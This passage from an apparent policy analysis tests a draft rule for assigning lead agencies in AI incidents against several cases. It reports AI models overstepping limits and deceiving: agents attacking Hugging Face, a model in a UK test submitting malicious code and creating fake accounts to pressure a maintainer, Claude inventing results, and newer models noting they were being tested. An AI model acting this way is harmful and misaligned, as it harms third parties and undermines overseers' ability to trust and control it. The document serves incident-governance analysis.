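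| About day 7 | The agents' instructions and the staff's account records show that nobody aimed them at Hugging Face | Safety agency |

The FBI would have led the case for about a week because of a suspicion that turned out to be wrong. That is tolerable because the suspicion was reasonable and the safety agency would have had the same records throughout. The mystery might also have been solved sooner, because an agency with the power to question developers could have followed up the OpenAI server name in Hugging Face's records.

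The date in the last row depends on the assumption that investigators could read the instructions within two days of OpenAI's announcement. In reality, the public got no outside account of them until 26 August. Once the case was returned to it, the safety agency could have compelled the disclosure of records about the earlier warnings, which OpenAI's invited reviewers had agreed not to examine.

OpenAI first understood the intrusion mainly as a security issue and later attributed it to misalignment, meaning that its models had pursued strategies nobody wanted (OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*). A rule that sorted cases by those labels might have moved the lead again. Under the draft rule the lead would stay the same, because the new label doesn't change the answer to whether a person aimed the agents.

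The rule does badly at preserving evidence in the first five days, because a preservation order needs a recipient and nobody knew then that OpenAI held the most important logs. One fix would be a general order, sent to every large developer when an unidentified AI agent attacks someone, to keep its agents' network records for a month. Developers would object to the storage bill and the implied accusation, but without such an order the responsible company could go on deleting records in good faith.

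The draft rule also works badly when states get involved, because a federal rule about the FBI would not have bound the state attorneys general who pursued OpenAI. An OpenAI engineer who spoke openly to the safety agency could later have found her words used in a state's lawsuit, unless Congress had barred that use too.

### The espionage campaign that used Claude

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic noticed suspicious activity. Over the next ten days it closed the accounts involved, notified affected organisations and contacted the authorities. On 13 November it published *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*. Anthropic concluded with high confidence that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude against about 30 targets, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and had succeeded in a few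 cases. It estimated that the model did 80% to 90% of the work, while people made a handful of important decisions in each operation.

This is an easy case for the police trigger because people opened the accounts and picked the targets. The AI's share of the work doesn't affect the decision. Anthropic would have had to call the safety agency within a day of realising what was happening. The FBI would have heard within two hours of that call and taken the lead within about eight hours.

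Attribution to a state would have come later, perhaps around the tenth day, and would not automatically have changed the lead agency again. Anthropic could see how the accounts behaved but not who paid the people behind them, so government analysts would have had to judge for themselves who was responsible. If they had concluded with at least moderate confidence that it was probably a Chinese agency, the NSA could have led the work abroad that only it could do. The FBI would have kept the domestic case. The military clause would never have applied, because this was spying and Anthropic had already closed the accounts.

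The rule also makes the safety agency responsible for working out why the model's safeguards failed and telling other developers, whose models the same group could try next. This work is easy to overlook in an espionage case. The public waited about two months for Anthropic's account, and some security researchers complained that it had too little technical detail for defenders to use or check. A safety agency could have sent developers a confidential warning in September.

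Its wider findings would need careful handling, though. Anthropic reported that Claude often overstated its results and sometimes invented them, which hindered the attackers. A safety investigator would normally want a developer to fix such a fault, but fixing this one would also have made the model more useful to spies.

The expiry clause is the rule's weak point. The FBI's lead would have come up for renewal four times before Anthropic published, and nobody would seriously have argued for returning the case on any of those dates. When the director finds that a human almost certainly directed the AI, a 90-day period would save effort with little downside.

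Ortega's scheme would also have handled this case better than the others. The model had been publicly released, and the campaign would have weakened any claim that the model's safeguards prevented serious misuse.

### The UK AI Security Institute's test

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates advanced models, tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 with internet access on and cyber safeguards off. During the test, the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute says no harm resulted. According to LawAI, four organisations had announced serious failures to contain AI agents by late August: the institute, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta.

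A British version of the rule would replace the FBI with the National Crime Agency, which handles serious cybercrime. The institute itself would be the obvious default lead, since no other civilian body in Britain knows as much about testing models. The rule would then give different results depending on whether the agency or the institute received the report.

If the maintainer calls first, police see several accounts working together to get harmful code accepted. This looks like a campaign run by people, so the estimated chance of human direction easily exceeds one in four, and the National Crime Agency takes the lead by about the eighth hour. It returns the case once the institute explains the test. If the institute notices first, it opens an investigation into its own test within the hour, orders itself to preserve the evidence and decides which of its staff to interview. It keeps the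 lead throughout because nobody aimed the model at the maintainer, so the police trigger never applies.

That is a bad answer, and nothing in the draft prevents it. The rule needs a clause that removes the safety agency from the case if it ran, commissioned or approved the activity under investigation, and removes a deciding official whose own department is involved. There is a precedent in England and Wales, where a police force must refer the case to the Independent Office for Police Conduct when someone dies after contact with the police.

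Finding a replacement is harder. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has the technical skill but belongs to GCHQ, an intelligence agency, so a security agency would take the lead only because the safety agency had a conflict of interest. Another country's institute, such as America's CAISI, could take the case, as the NTSB did when Egypt let it investigate EgyptAir 990. But CAISI has run joint tests with the British institute and might be reluctant to embarrass it. A small standing panel of aviation and rail investigators, with engineers on loan from universities, seems a better choice, though it would be slower in the first days.

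In October the two organisations involved each published an assessment. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* describes how the institute replayed the scenario and told the model that the target was a real, unrelated person. This did not lower the rate of attacks, although the model often said, when asked separately, that attacking would be harmful. Newer Claude models attacked less but more often said they were being tested, which makes their better behaviour harder to interpret. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* calls the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

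These findings are frank and useful, and a criminal investigation would probably not have produced them. But both documents are mainly about the model. An independent investigator would also have asked who approved live internet access with the safeguards off, and whether anyone objected.

The United States could face a worse version of the same problem. If a model escaped from a classified test at the NSA, the safety agency might not learn that the test had taken place.

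### The outages of November 2026

Between 11 and 17 November 2026, technology failures hit Microsoft 365, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the NSA, and a network fault at the Federal Aviation Administration caused the longest nationwide grounding of flights in 25 years. The government and the companies said they had no evidence that the outages were linked or caused by a cyberattack, according to the Associated Press (2026) in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*. Microsoft said AI had not caused its outage.

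The rule does not apply in the first hours of each failure, because it covers harm caused by an AI system's actions and no one had identified such a system. The companies would have repaired their own networks, with help from CISA if they wanted it, and the FAA would have investigated its own fault. That is the right response to any single outage, because large failures of this kind often turn out to be mistakes, like the faulty CrowdStrike update of 2024.

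Five outages in a week would have put an official under pressure to treat them as an attack. The cluster is some evidence of a shared cause, but that cause could also have been rushed patching. The Associated Press describes organisations racing to patch flaws that AI had found, and hurried patches can break things. Rushed patching would be about as likely as a hidden attacker to produce a run of failures, so the cluster does little to show which was responsible. Without other evidence, such as an unexplained login, the estimated probability of an attack would have stayed well below one in four, and the FBI would not have taken the lead.

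The rule therefore avoids a false alarm, but it also leaves nobody to investigate whether AI is finding flaws faster than organisations can safely repair them. That would be a safety problem with a common cause, which five separate repair teams are unlikely to find. The safety agency has no case to open because no AI system misbehaved.

The NSA's outage is the most awkward of the five cases. The director of national intelligence attributed it to patching and may well have been right. But the director oversees the intelligence agencies and leads the White House's AI task force, and a safety agency without cleared staff could not have checked the explanation.

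The safety agency could be allowed to open a brief inquiry whenever several serious failures might share an AI-related cause. It would have access to the repair records but no power to take over from anyone else. Arnold and Llerena's condition that each investigation stay bound to a single incident raises a fair concern about this proposal, because almost any outage might have some distant connection with AI. A one-month limit and a published finding at the end would keep the inquiry small. In November, it could have started by asking all five organisations what they patched that week and why they did it then.
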